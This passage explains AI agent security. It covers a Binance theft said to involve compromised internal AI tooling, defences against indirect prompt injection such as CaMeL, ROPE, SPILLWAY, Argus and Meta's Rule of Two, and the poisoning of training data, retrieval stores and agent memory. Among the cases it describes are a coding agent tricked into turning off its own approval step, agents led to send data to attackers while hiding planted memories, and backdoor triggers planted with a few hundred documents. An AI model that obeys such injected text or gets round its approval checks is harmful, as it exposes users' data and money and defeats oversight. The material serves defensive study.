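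On October 29, the attackers logged on to the other wallet engineer's computer, deployed a container with the stolen credentials and started a malicious script. Between 20:05 and 20:09 UTC, five of Binance's internet-connected wallets sent 233.46 million units of the currency XRP to an address the attackers controlled. They then took other currencies, including bitcoin. AsiaOne's *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $8b attack* (2026) reports that Binance received an internal alert and moved to suspend withdrawals, but this alone could not stop every transfer. The company had to build new procedures to revoke the attackers' authorisations, and the last unauthorised transfer came at 23:56, nearly four hours after the first.

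By November 3, about $2.85 billion of the stolen assets, or 45%, had been frozen or intercepted, according to *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026). Binance promised to cover its customers' losses. The FBI blamed a North Korean hacking group, and North Korea denied it.

Binance has published little about the AI tool. Its report lists "compromised internal AI tooling" among the attackers' techniques and describes them moving through the tool from one engineer's computer to two others on October 20. Muncaster's account of the report doesn't mention prompt injection or explain how the tool gave access to the other machines. The attackers may have misled a model, used the tool's existing access as the engineer would have, or altered the tool to deliver malicious software to colleagues. Constantin's article opens with the attackers using the tool to take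 control of the wallets, but its timeline has them using it to reach the wallet developers' systems nine days before the theft.

Binance has since rebuilt the tool and its access controls. This is weak evidence that the tool had too much access, because a company would probably do the same after any break-in of this size.

Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, told The Jerusalem Post (*Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*) that the only new element was that the attackers used the victim's own AI. Segal said the other elements were a poisoned package manager, a fake recruiter, a malicious file, reused credentials and an overly broad deployment permission, and that none of them required a model. Cybore sells software that detects suspicious activity in video calls, so it has some interest in publicizing fake interviews, but the published timeline supports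 Segal's point. Criminals were using all of those methods before companies had AI tools, and Binance might have lost the money even without an AI tool if the attackers had found another way from the second engineer's computer to the wallet team.

The clearest confused deputy in the theft may have been a system with no AI in it. Binance said in its first statement, *Security Incident Update*, that it had found no evidence that the wallets' private keys, the secret numbers that authorise transfers, had leaked. If none had leaked, the attackers did not need to steal the keys, because Binance's own systems approved the transfers for them.

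## Designs that limit what a misled agent can do

No known training method or filter stops every injection, so developers also plan for an agent that obeys one. If a hostile e-mail persuades the shop's assistant to refund 900 euros for a coffee grinder that cost 60, a refund tool that rejects any amount above the price paid will still block the refund.

### Permissions, credentials and isolation

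OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for companies' security staff, recommends limiting an agent's authority to the task it was given. In one of its examples, an agent that processes invoices tries to renew a software subscription that is about to lapse. The supplier and the amount may be permitted, but nobody asked the agent to enter into a contract. Routine invoices should go through, but a new commitment should need separate approval.

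Credentials can enforce this limit. When a task begins, the company's login system issues a token that records which agent is acting, for whom and why. The agent's software exchanges the token for a narrower credential that works for one service and soon expires. In the shop, it might allow one refund on order 4821 within ten minutes. OpenAI also advises keeping credentials out of the model's context, because a misled model could repeat them.

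Developers can limit what an agent can reach on a computer by running it in a sandbox, an environment separated from the rest of the machine. The sandbox contains only the files the task needs and no saved logins. A network filter lets the agent contact only listed destinations. Developers need to choose these destinations carefully because a listed service may fetch unlisted addresses on request, as a Microsoft service did in the EchoLeak flaw.

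The agent must not be able to change these controls. Kashyap, Shivakumar and colleagues (2026), in *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection*, cite a 2025 flaw in GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant. Instructions hidden in a project could make the agent turn off its own approval step by editing a settings file, then run the attacker's command without asking.

Human approval also covers only the step a person is asked to approve. OpenAI points out that if an agent has already read sensitive records, their contents might still leave by another permitted route, even when a person must approve outgoing messages.

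### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is a simple test for deciding when an agent needs supervision. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

- It processes untrusted input.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change something or communicate externally.

If a task needs all three properties, a person or another reliable check has to approve the agent's actions. The rule builds on Willison's three conditions for data theft, but its last property also covers changes such as refunds and deletions.

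Meta gives three examples of such limits. A travel assistant reads the web and has access to its user's private details, so the user confirms every booking. A research agent that browses freely uses a browser with no logged-in accounts. A coding agent that can change a company's live systems reads only material from trusted authors. An agent's permissions can also change partway through a session. For instance, it can lose the ability to communicate before it opens internal files.

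The shop's assistant has all three properties, so under the rule the shop must either deny it access to sensitive data and payments or have staff approve its actions. Meta presents the rule as a supplement to least privilege. The rule does not prevent an agent from making its own mistakes or including false statements in its answers.

### A planner that never reads the e-mail

Another approach splits the agent into two models. Simon Willison proposed this in 2023 and describes it in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025). The planner, called the privileged model in the literature, receives the user's request and decides which tools to use, but never receives untrusted content. The reader, called the quarantined model, processes that content but has no tools. The planner refers to the reader's results by name, as a programmer uses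 a variable, without access to their contents.

An injection can then no longer add an action, but it can still corrupt a value. Suppose a user asks the agent to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in some meeting notes. An attacker who can edit the notes can make the reader return a different address, and the agent will send the document to the attacker even though the planner's plan is correct.

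Google DeepMind's CaMeL (2025), short for "Capabilities for Machine Learning", was designed to close this gap. The planner writes its plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python. A separate piece of software, the interpreter, runs the program and attaches two kinds of label to every value. *Sources* record where the value came from, and *readers* record who may see it (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, *CaMeLoT*, 2026). A value computed from others inherits their labels. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a small function that allows or refuses the call based on the tool, the values and their labels, without using a language model.

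### One refund request, step by step

Suppose an employee of the shop asks the assistant to read the e-mail about order 4821 and, if the grinder arrived broken, refund the amount the customer asks for and send a confirmation. The e-mail reports a crack and demands 900 euros. It also contains instructions to pay a different account and send the shop's customer list to an outside address.

The shop's developers have written two policies. The first allows a refund only if the order number comes from the employee, the payment card comes from the shop's records, and any amount taken from an e-mail does not exceed the price paid. The second allows a message to go only to people listed as readers in the labels on its contents.

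The planner sees the employee's request and a description of the tools, and writes five steps:

| Step | Values and their sources | Permitted readers | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Look up order 4821 | Price (60 euros), card and customer's address, from the shop's records | Staff and this customer | Allow, because the step only reads |
| 2. Fetch the e-mail | Full text, from an outside sender | Staff and the sender | Allow, because the step only reads |
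| 3. Ask the reader for two facts | "Broken: yes" and "amount: 900", both from the e-mail | Staff and the sender | Allow, because the reader has no tools |
| 4. Issue the refund | Order number from the employee, card from the shop's records, amount from the e-mail | Staff and this customer | Refuse, because 900 is more than 60 |
| 5. Send a confirmation | Address from the shop's records, wording from the plan | Staff and this customer | Not reached |

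The program stops at step 4 and shows the employee the refused refund. If the employee makes a new request for 60 euros, the employee is now the source of the amount, so the interpreter allows the refund. It then allows the confirmation, which goes to an address on the list of readers.

The e-mail's other two instructions have no effect. The planner never read them, and although they may have influenced the reader, it can return only a yes or no and a number. The card came from the shop's records, and no step in the plan sends a customer list.

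### CaMeL's results on AgentDojo

In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested CaMeL on an extended version of AgentDojo, the benchmark with simulated accounts. They divided each setting's tools among several specialised agents under a coordinating agent, and ran CaMeL separately in every agent. The table shows, for each model, the share of 949 test cases in which the attacker achieved their goal.

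| Model | Undefended | With CaMeL |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% |

The team used no policies, so the whole reduction came from separating the planner from the reader. The test provides little evidence about whether this separation helps GPT-5.5, because that model withstood every attack without it. Stronger attacks might have succeeded against the unprotected model.

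Reports differ widely on how much these designs reduce the number of tasks an agent completes. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) says CaMeL performs tasks on AgentDojo about as well as an undefended agent. But in tests of an adapted version on the original benchmark, reported in *SecureClaw* (2026), none of 629 attacks succeeded and the agent completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, about half as many as with SecureClaw's own defence. On a separate set of industrial tasks, Peters-Gill and colleagues measured an average loss of 21.6 percentage points across their five models, and 13.4 points for the two strongest.

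Part of the difference may come from the set-up. CaMeL's planner has to write code to handle a tool's result before the result is available, so it needs an exact description of the format. AgentDojo's standard tool descriptions don't include this, and Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add it before CaMeL performed reasonably.

### What the guarantee leaves out

CaMeL guarantees control-flow integrity, which means the agent can take only the actions in a plan based on the user's request and other trusted information. Untrusted content cannot add a step, but it can still influence which planned steps the agent takes.

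In the refund example, the customer may be lying about the crack. The reader returns "broken: yes", the program follows the branch that issues a refund, and a request for 60 euros passes every policy. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) calls this branch steering and demonstrates it on agents that operate a screen, where plans usually include a step for closing cookie notices. A fake notice inside an advertisement got the agent to click through to the attacker's site. Policies are little help there, because the position of a click on the screen doesn't show what the click will do.

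The guarantee also assumes that the user's request is trustworthy, as Tallam and Miller (2025) note in *Operationalizing CaMeL*. If the employee pasted the customer's e-mail into the request, the planner would read the hostile instructions directly. Tallam and Miller add that CaMeL does not cover side channels, which leak information indirectly, such as through the timing of an action.

Agents that delegate to each other create another vulnerability. In a demonstration by Peters-Gill and colleagues, in which every agent ran CaMeL, a user asked for a summary of job applicants to be sent to a colleague on Slack. One agent read the applicant database, which contained an injection. The coordinating agent put the summary into its instruction to a third agent, whose planner treated the whole instruction as a trusted request and added a step that e-mailed the data to an outsider. All the attacks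 that succeeded against CaMeL in the table above worked this way.

The team's fix gives agents two channels, one for instructions and one for data that the receiving planner can't see. The interpreter rejects any instruction that contains a tool's output. With this change, no attack succeeded on any of the five models, but the completion rate for industrial tasks fell by another 3.2 points on average.

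### Three designs from 2026

CaMeL replaces the way an agent normally works, which three newer designs try to avoid. *ROPE* (Ma, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) lets the agent plan as it goes but checks the origin of sensitive values, such as the recipient of a payment. Before each task, a language model reads the user's request and decides which sources may supply each of these values. It can accept the request itself, a source that the user named and the platform has authenticated, or the user's protected records. When the agent proposes an action, ordinary code checks whether the value appears in an accepted source. For example, if a user asks for a reply to Lily, the agent can take the address from Lily's authenticated e-mail but not from a web page that lists an address for her.

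*SPILLWAY* (Lim, Chang and Lee, 2026) avoids making a separate decision for each task by relying on the named fields in which tools return information. An e-mail's sender has its own field, while an injection is usually in the body. SPILLWAY allows an action if the recipient was named by the user or returned by a tool in an identity field, and fixed rules cover some other cases. It also deletes text that looks like an instruction to the agent. A local model can restore some refused actions, but not those whose recipient appeared in the deleted text.

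Argus, which Kashyap and colleagues built, works in the kernel, the core of the operating system. It uses the user's request to determine which files the agent may change and which internet hosts it may contact. When a program started by the agent tries to send data, or to delete or change files outside its working folder, the kernel holds the operation until Argus has checked it. A small language model judges the cases that fixed rules can't settle. Argus also marks any program that has read a stored credential and watches more closely where that program sends data. If Argus finds a violation, it stops only the offending program, and the agent can try another way.

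| Design | What it tracks | What it blocks | Attack success rate, without and with it | Ordinary tasks completed, without and with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROPE | The origin of sensitive values | Values from sources the task does not authorise | 49.6%, 0.3% | 46.7%, 36.7% |
| SPILLWAY | The origin of recipients and accounts | Actions aimed at unapproved recipients | 30.5%, 0.0% | 54.0%, 52.2% |
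| Argus | Files, connections and running programs | Operations that the request does not cover | 54.5%, 25.9% | 98.4%, 97.75% |

The rows are not comparable because they come from different models and benchmarks. ROPE's figures are for GPT-4o-mini on AgentDyn, a benchmark whose tasks force the agent to change its plans. SPILLWAY's are averages for three small models on AgentDojo, and Argus's are averages for four larger models on a benchmark that Argus's designers built. All attack rates are shares of test cases.

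SPILLWAY's designers also ran ROPE with its original routing model. SPILLWAY completed more tasks under attack than ROPE, 61.2% versus 53.0% on AgentDojo and 44.8% versus 38.5% on AgentDyn. ROPE let some attacks through in three of the seven settings, at rates of up to 4.8%, while SPILLWAY let none through. One of the patterns that SPILLWAY deletes is the template of AgentDojo's standard attack, which would inflate the result. However, in tests on one model, the check on recipients stopped every attack even without the deletion.

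SPILLWAY's reported zero covers only attacks that redirect an action to someone the user never named. It excludes attacks that send harmful content to a legitimate recipient, which ROPE's results include. Of the 51 attacks that got past ROPE in the main tests, 21 put something harmful, such as a phishing link, into a message to an approved recipient. Another 23 only changed what the agent told its user, such as by making it recommend a certain hotel.

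Argus blocked far fewer attacks. With GPT-5.1, the most easily misled of the four models, it cut the attack success rate from 97.3% to 38.9%. It did well against attacks that involved running a command or stealing a credential, but poorly against those that used web requests and file reads that looked like ordinary work. With one model, GLM-5.2, it also raised false alarms on 27.9% of harmless runs. In the same benchmark, CaMeL stopped fewer attacks on GPT-5.1 than Argus did (54.8% versus 61.1%) and completed fewer tasks (77.0% versus 98.2%).

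Argus would be a poor defence against false refunds at the shop. At the operating system level, refunds of 60 euros and 900 euros look the same, since both are a permitted connection to the payment provider. Argus is better suited to a coding agent, which does most of its damage through files and commands.

### Who writes the rules?

CaMeL's designers acknowledge that somebody has to write its policies and keep them up to date. Willison is nervous about any system that relies on ordinary users to do this. He has worked on application security for two decades and still hasn't fully figured out Amazon's cloud permissions. The shop's refund rule fits in a sentence, but a rule for which documents an office assistant may send to which people would be much longer and would change whenever somebody joined a project.

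The newer designs automate some of this work. For ROPE, Claude Opus 4.8 drafted the default rules once for each setting, the researchers reviewed them, and the same model then adapted them to each request. When the cheaper Gemini 3 Flash adapted the rules instead, it loosened 67 defaults over 60 tasks, compared with two for Opus, and the attack success rate rose from 0.3% to 5.8%. Ma and colleagues suggest forbidding the model to loosen any default. With that restriction, no attack succeeded, but agents with cheaper models setting the rules completed at most 18.3% of tasks, half as many as with Opus.

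CaMeL's policies check one tool call at a time, so they can't easily express a rule such as "every incident ticket must be resolved or passed on before the agent finishes". An extension by Nikolaou and colleagues can translate such rules from plain English into formal logic and check the whole plan before any tool runs. If the plan breaks a rule, the planner receives an example of the violation and can try again. A person still has to decide on the rules, and the system would enforce a mistranslated rule as strictly as a correct one.

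### Tasks that need the forbidden access

One AgentDyn task is to fetch an electricity bill from a website and pay it. The supplier's account number appears only in the bill, which an attacker could have altered, so ROPE refuses the payment whether or not the number is correct. Ma and colleagues found that 83 tasks failed because the user's request relied on content ROPE could not trust to supply a sensitive value. In their tests, CaMeL, which needs its whole plan in advance, completed none of AgentDyn's tasks.

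Agents that operate a screen have a similar problem, because the right next click depends on what appears on it. Foerster and colleagues adapted CaMeL by having the planner write out alternatives for whatever might happen. The plans averaged 213 lines of code, compared with 52 for AgentDojo tasks, and about half of each plan went unused. The adapted agents kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models without the restriction.

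Some designers accept this loss in exchange for security. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, quotes a paper by researchers from IBM, Google, Microsoft and elsewhere, who say their designs prevent agents from solving arbitrary tasks but consider the trade-off worthwhile. Others expect the loss to shrink. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that stronger models generally coped better with CaMeL's restrictions, and Ma and colleagues suggest that platforms could certify more content. If the electricity company signed its bills, for example, ROPE could accept the account number.

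Better planning can't settle every case, though. When a user tells an agent to do whatever an unverified document says, recording where the instructions came from doesn't help the agent tell honest ones from hostile ones. The objection is therefore strongest against general-purpose assistants and weaker against a refund assistant, whose developers can list the few things it does every day.

### Approval by people who have stopped reading

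Most of these designs rely on a person to approve actions that the rules don't allow automatically. CaMeL can ask the user to approve a refused action, and the Rule of Two requires approval or another reliable check when an agent has all three properties. If requests are too frequent, people may start approving them without reading. CaMeL's designers call this user fatigue, and Meta lists a user "blindly confirming" a warning among the ways its rule can fail. Willison cites Troy Hunt, a security researcher who fell for a phishing message while jet-lagged, as an example.

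None of these sources measured how often people approve harmful actions, so the size of the problem is uncertain. But harmful requests can be easy to miss when they are rare. If an employee approves 200 refunds a day and one in 1,000 is fraudulent, the employee sees about one bad request a week among 999 good ones.

One remedy is to ask people for approval less often. In OpenAI's invoice example, a person is asked to approve only the new commitment. SPILLWAY returns a refused action to the agent with a request to use values from the user's own instructions, and Argus lets the agent look for another way to finish the task. Meta is studying whether other AI systems could approve some actions, but a model that reads the same untrusted content could be misled too.

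The approval request can also be more informative. If the misled agent writes the explanation, the employee may see a plausible justification for a generous refund. CaMeL's interpreter labels each value with its source, so it could instead show that the 900-euro figure came from the customer's e-mail and that the shop's records list a price of 60 euros.

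## Poisoned training data, document stores and memories

A hostile e-mail usually affects the shop's assistant only while the assistant is handling it. An attacker can affect the assistant for longer by planting material in the model's training data or in the documents and notes it searches. Researchers call this data poisoning. An attacker could poison four bodies of text that the assistant relies on.

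| Where | Who can write there | How long the effect lasts | How to remove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining data, the web text from which a model first learns language | Anyone who can publish or edit a page that ends up in the dataset | As long as the model is in use, unless later training weakens it | Train further on clean data, or retrain from scratch |
| Fine-tuning data, the smaller set of examples that adapts a model to a job | Staff, contractors, and customers whose messages become examples | Until the developer replaces the fine-tuned model | Delete the examples and repeat the fine-tuning from the earlier model |
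| Document store, such as the shop's help library | Staff, suppliers, and anyone whose posts or files the shop imports | As long as the document stays in the store | Delete the document and its copies |
| Saved memory, the notes an agent keeps between tasks | The user, the agent, and indirectly anyone whose text the agent reads | Until somebody deletes the note | Delete the note and any others based on it |

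The shop can delete a bad help document in a minute once it has identified it. If the trouble comes from a web page in the training data of its provider's model, the shop can't retrain the model and would probably never find out which page caused it.

### Altering a web-scale dataset for $60

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) examines whether an outsider could get material into a real dataset. Hundreds of earlier papers had assumed that an attacker could alter training data and studied the effects. Many large image datasets are only lists of web addresses with captions, because the pictures would fill hundreds of terabytes and often belong to other people. Each developer who uses such a list downloads the pictures from the original sites. By then some of the sites' domain names have expired, and anyone who buys one can put different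 pictures at the old addresses.

The team calculated that $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of the pictures in LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two widely used datasets. For LAION-400M, that is about 40,000 pictures. Earlier experiments had planted backdoors by poisoning shares that small. For $1,000, an attacker could have controlled at least 0.02% of each of the ten datasets studied, and 0.79% of the most exposed one. Older datasets were easier to poison because more of their domain names had expired.

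Datasets built from scheduled copies of Wikipedia could also be poisoned. The copying program visited articles in a predictable order, so an attacker could make a false edit just before the program reached an article. Volunteers undo most vandalism within minutes, but the false edit would remain in the copy after they had removed it from the site.

Carlini and colleagues knew of no real attack of either kind. They warned the maintainers of all ten datasets, and six adopted the check they recommended, a fingerprint for every file.

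### Why 250 documents were enough

Researchers used to describe poisoning as a share of the training data, often 0.1%. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, 0.1% is 260 million tokens, or roughly 155,000 documents of about 1,700 tokens each. On this view, larger models are harder to poison because they are trained on more clean text.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested this by training models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. They trained every size on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for making the best use of a computing budget, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice that amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the data and trained every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

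The planted behaviour was harmless. When a trigger phrase appeared, the model was supposed to produce gibberish, and otherwise it was supposed to write normally. The team chose this because it could measure the effect without any further training. Its measure was perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict. If a model gives the n tokens of a text the probabilities p₁ to pₙ, then

perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + … + ln pₙ) / n)

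A perplexity of 50 means the text is as unpredictable as a choice among 50 equally likely tokens at each step. The team compared the models' output with and without the trigger on 300 prompts and counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

With 250 poisoned documents, perplexity rose by more than 200 at every model size. With 100, the attack failed. The 13-billion-parameter model had read more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest one, yet needed no more poison. The 250 documents contained 250 × 1,680 = 420,000 tokens, and

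420,000 / 260,000,000,000 = 0.0000016, or 0.00016%

of the largest model's training data. For the 600-million-parameter model, the same documents made up 0.0035%.

The number of poisoned examples also mattered most in two smaller experiments. In one, the trigger made a model switch from English to German. In the other, the team fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, to obey harmful requests when a trigger was present. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference. Souly and colleagues note that larger models learn from fewer examples, which may offset the dilution. The attacker may also benefit because the model cannot learn a different response to the trigger from clean text, which does not contain it.

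The study does not show that 250 documents can make a finished product dangerous. Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and a harmful one might need more examples. The largest model had 13 billion parameters, far fewer than leading models probably have. The team tested the gibberish backdoor before the training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In the language-switching experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor.

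### Backdoors after later training

Two studies from 2026 followed planted material through the later stages. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to plant a backdoor that would make an agent run an attacker's program on its user's machine. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned, then used only clean data to turn the models into agents that run commands on a computer.

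The team gave each agent 32 attempts at every prompt and counted the attack as successful if at least one contained the attacker's command. With a trigger that occurs naturally in some users' requests, the attack succeeded on 13.1% of prompts for the smallest model, 51.9% for the middle one and 92.7% for the largest. When the trigger was a rare string that the attacker would have to place where the agent reads it, the largest model's rate was 10.5%. Without a trigger, the command appeared in at most 0.06% of samples. The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on ordinary tests, so those tests would not have revealed the backdoor.

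Smaller shares worked much less well. In single training runs of the largest model with the rare trigger, the success rate was 20.0% with 0.1% of the data poisoned, 0.8% with 0.01%, and 1.4% with 0.0005%. The last share was 2,500 documents, ten times the 250 that had been enough for gibberish, so that figure doesn't carry over to this kind of action. Hu and colleagues did not test the more effective trigger at the lower shares.

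Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, studied an easier way into the data, the comment sections of other people's websites. They estimated the chance that a planted comment would end up in a training set as the product of three probabilities:

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 = 0.0013, or 0.13%

The first is the share of about 182,000 crawled pages that had comments. The second is the share of those comments that remained after the page was converted to plain text, and the third is the share of the remaining pages that passed the filters used for an open training dataset. At this rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 planted documents into the final data, which is feasible with automated software. The team simulated the comments instead of posting them, so it did not measure how many a site's own spam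 protection would have blocked. Advertisements did not work as a way to plant text, because the crawler doesn't save their text.

The team then tried to make models of up to 1.3 billion parameters favour one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. With 0.1% of the data poisoned, the largest model favoured the planted company in 71.5% of test questions, compared with 52.5% for a clean model. After fine-tuning on clean conversations, the figures were 54.0% and 51.3%. Larger models lost more of the planted preference than small ones, whereas in the study by Hu and colleagues the larger agents were easier to backdoor. The difference may come from the planted behaviour, which was a general preference in one study and a command tied to a trigger in the other, or from how the models were trained. Neither study is a good basis for predicting results in a model a hundred times larger.

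### Planted pages in real datasets

Some people now poison training data openly, as a protest. In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) traced the output of three tools that opponents of AI use against training-data crawlers. One serves crawlers text and code with deliberate errors. The other two are "tarpits", which generate endless pages to waste a crawler's time. Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers build datasets from, contained 564 different documents from three addresses that people had disclosed on Reddit. One tarpit page also reached FineWeb, a published training dataset.

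This confirms that planted pages can get through, but not that they have changed any model. The total of 564 is more than twice the 250 documents in the 2025 study, but those documents all taught the same response to the same trigger. Unrelated errors would probably have a much weaker effect.

### Ninety bad examples in a fine-tuning set

Fewer people can write to fine-tuning data, but each example has more influence on the model. Suppose the shop fine-tunes a model on its old support conversations. Customers wrote one side of every conversation, and contractors may have chosen which ones to include.

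In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), poisoning 90 of 24,500 training examples made the attack succeed on more than 90% of prompts that contained the trigger. Those 90 were 2% of the 4,500 examples that taught the model to refuse harmful requests. Without the trigger, the attack's success rate stayed near zero.

A later round of training on clean comparisons between better and worse answers deactivated this backdoor, but some backdoors have survived safety training. A developer who doesn't know the trigger also has no direct way to check whether the repair worked. It is safer to keep a copy of the model from before the fine-tuning and fine-tune it again on clean examples, if the developer can tell which ones are clean.

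### Fingerprints, provenance and filters

The check that six datasets adopted uses a cryptographic hash, a short number computed from a file's contents. If anyone alters the file, its hash changes. The dataset's maintainer publishes a hash alongside each picture's address, and the download program discards any picture whose hash does not match. The check prevents the $60 attack, but it also discards pictures that a site has merely resized or saved in another format, and it does not detect material that was already bad when the maintainer collected it. For Wikipedia, Carlini and colleagues recommended copying articles in random order, or waiting long enough for volunteers to undo false edits.

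Provenance, a verifiable record of where data came from, lets a developer prefer some sources to others. Graf and colleagues suggest separating comments from the main text of a page and giving less weight to pages where anyone can post without an account. But a record of who supplied a text doesn't show whether it is true. Stricter rules are also harder to adopt for languages with little text online, because the developer has less text to spare. In those languages, an attacker needs fewer pages to make up a noticeable share of the data.

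Filters for training data mostly check form, so they can miss code that is tidy but uses the wrong formula. Zhang and colleagues found errors such as invented facts or broken logic in 66.5% of the code samples from the poisoning service. A standard code filter still passed 93.6% of the samples, compared with 95.0% of real code.

Selecting training data for quality can increase the share that is poisoned. *High-quality Data Do not Mean Safe! Poisoning LLMs after Data Selection* (2026) mixed 100 poisoned examples with 1,900 clean ones, then used selection programs to discard 90% of the mixture. In one version of the attack, more than 90 of the poisoned examples survived, raising their share of the data from 5% to over 45%.

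Programs that look for unusual text can also miss poison that looks ordinary. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested three such detectors on examples contributed by a crowd, and in most set-ups they found none of the poisoned examples. If a few poisoned documents are enough for an attack to work, a filter has to catch nearly all of them. A filter that removed 90% of 2,500 poisoned documents would leave 250.

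### Searching a model for a trigger

A developer who downloads a model usually can't inspect its training data and has to examine the model instead. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that looks for backdoor behaviour the model has learned. It doesn't look for malicious code in the model's files, which ordinary malware scanners can detect.

The scanner relies on three patterns that Microsoft found in backdoored models. These models tend to memorise the poisoned examples, so the scanner has the model generate text, collects suspicious fragments from it and tries each one as a possible trigger. A real trigger draws the model's attention away from the rest of the prompt and makes the output much less varied. Parts of a trigger often work too, so the scanner doesn't need to find the exact phrase. It also needs no information about the trigger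 or the planted behaviour.

Microsoft tested the scanner on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner identified 36 of 41 poisoned models and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. With only 13 clean models, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 21%, at 95% confidence.

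The scanner needs the model's files, so the shop can't use it on a model that runs only on a provider's servers. It works best when the trigger always produces the same response. A trigger that makes the model write insecure code is harder to reconstruct because the code is different each time. Microsoft has not tried the scanner on models that process images, and recommends using it alongside other defences.

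A backdoor may also rarely show in the text a model generates. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested a model whose backdoor was triggered by any expression of obsessive interest in Harry Potter. Only one of the 512 texts the model generated without a prompt was related to the backdoor.

Finding a trigger does not necessarily show how to remove the behaviour it causes. *LLM Forensics* (2026) examined models that switched from English to French or German in response to a trigger. Some internal features detected the trigger almost perfectly but did not necessarily control the switch. Disabling certain other features suppressed the switch.

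Since a developer can't rule out a backdoor, Hu and colleagues consider it more practical to check an agent's actions before they take effect. A refund tool with a fixed limit enforces that limit whether a hostile e-mail or a backdoor caused the request. Separating a planner from untrusted text, as CaMeL does, helps less if the planner has the backdoor and the user's own request contains the trigger.

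### False passages in a help library

A document store is easier to poison than a training set because a planted text only has to outrank the few passages on the same subject. Suppose the shop's library holds 10,000 passages and the assistant fetches the five closest to each question. If a dozen passages deal with cracked grinders, a false one on that subject has to outrank only some of those twelve, and the rest of the library hardly matters. *Detectable Epistemic Attack Layers* (2026) cites a study by Zou and colleagues (2024) in which attacks on such systems had high success rates with only a handful of planted texts.

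A poisoned passage takes effect as soon as the assistant retrieves it, without any training. It doesn't have to contain an instruction. An imported forum post might just state that the shop refunds grinders for five years.

The main defence is to restrict who can add or change documents. The shop could let only two employees do this, keep forum posts in a separate library, and record who supplied each passage and when. After an incident, it could remove everything from one source at once. Restricting access doesn't help if an approved supplier sends a manual with a false claim, or if one of the two employees imports a folder without reading it.

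### Memories an outsider can plant

An agent writes its own memory, so an outsider without write access can still add to it by getting the agent to save something, usually through an indirect prompt injection. The saved note may then carry more authority than the text it came from, because many products put memories into the system prompt, which ranks above text from tools.

Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues (2026) tested memory poisoning in *Trojan Hippo Bench*, using a simulated e-mail assistant with four types of memory. The attacker sent one e-mail to plant a note in the assistant's memory. The note was supposed to stay inactive until the user discussed a subject such as health or taxes, and then make the assistant send the user's message to the attacker. Before the test, an automated search improved the e-mails against a practice version of the assistant. After 100 harmless sessions,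 the attack still succeeded in up to 100% of runs with Gemini 3.1 Pro and up to 85% with GPT-5-mini, depending on the type of memory.

*When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (July 2026) used a stricter test, in which one e-mail had to make an agent save a false memory, keep the agent's reply free of any sign of it, and change what the agent did later. The attack did all three in 87.5% of 56 test cases with OpenClaw, a personal agent running GPT-5.4, and in 71.4% with an agent built on Anthropic's Claude Code toolkit running Sonnet 4.6. It remained effective against the defences tested. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) reports a lower average success rate of about 50% for a wider range of memory attacks on two agents. Agents that read and wrote their memory more freely were easier to attack.

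### Limiting and undoing what an agent remembers

Das and colleagues also tested four restrictions on memory. The table gives their results for Gemini 3.1 Pro with two types of memory, a searchable archive of past conversations and a short list of notes. Attack rates are shares of runs after 100 harmless sessions, and task rates are averages over seven kinds of ordinary task.

| Restriction | Archive: attacks | Archive: tasks | List: attacks | List: tasks |
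|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 99% | 85% | 74% |
| Save only what the user wrote | 5% | 89% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Save nothing more in a session once the agent has read e-mail | 5% | 71% | 0% | 54% |
| Cut every saved entry to 80 characters | 30% | 89% | 85% | 59% |
| Block sending once outside text, or a memory based on it, is in the session | 0% | 71% | 0% | 51% |

The length limit was the weakest because a short enough injection fits within it. Blocking all sending was the safest, and Das and colleagues proved that it stops the attack as long as the software labels every piece of outside text correctly. But under this rule the shop's assistant can't read an e-mail and then answer it without a person's help, and answering e-mail is most of its work.

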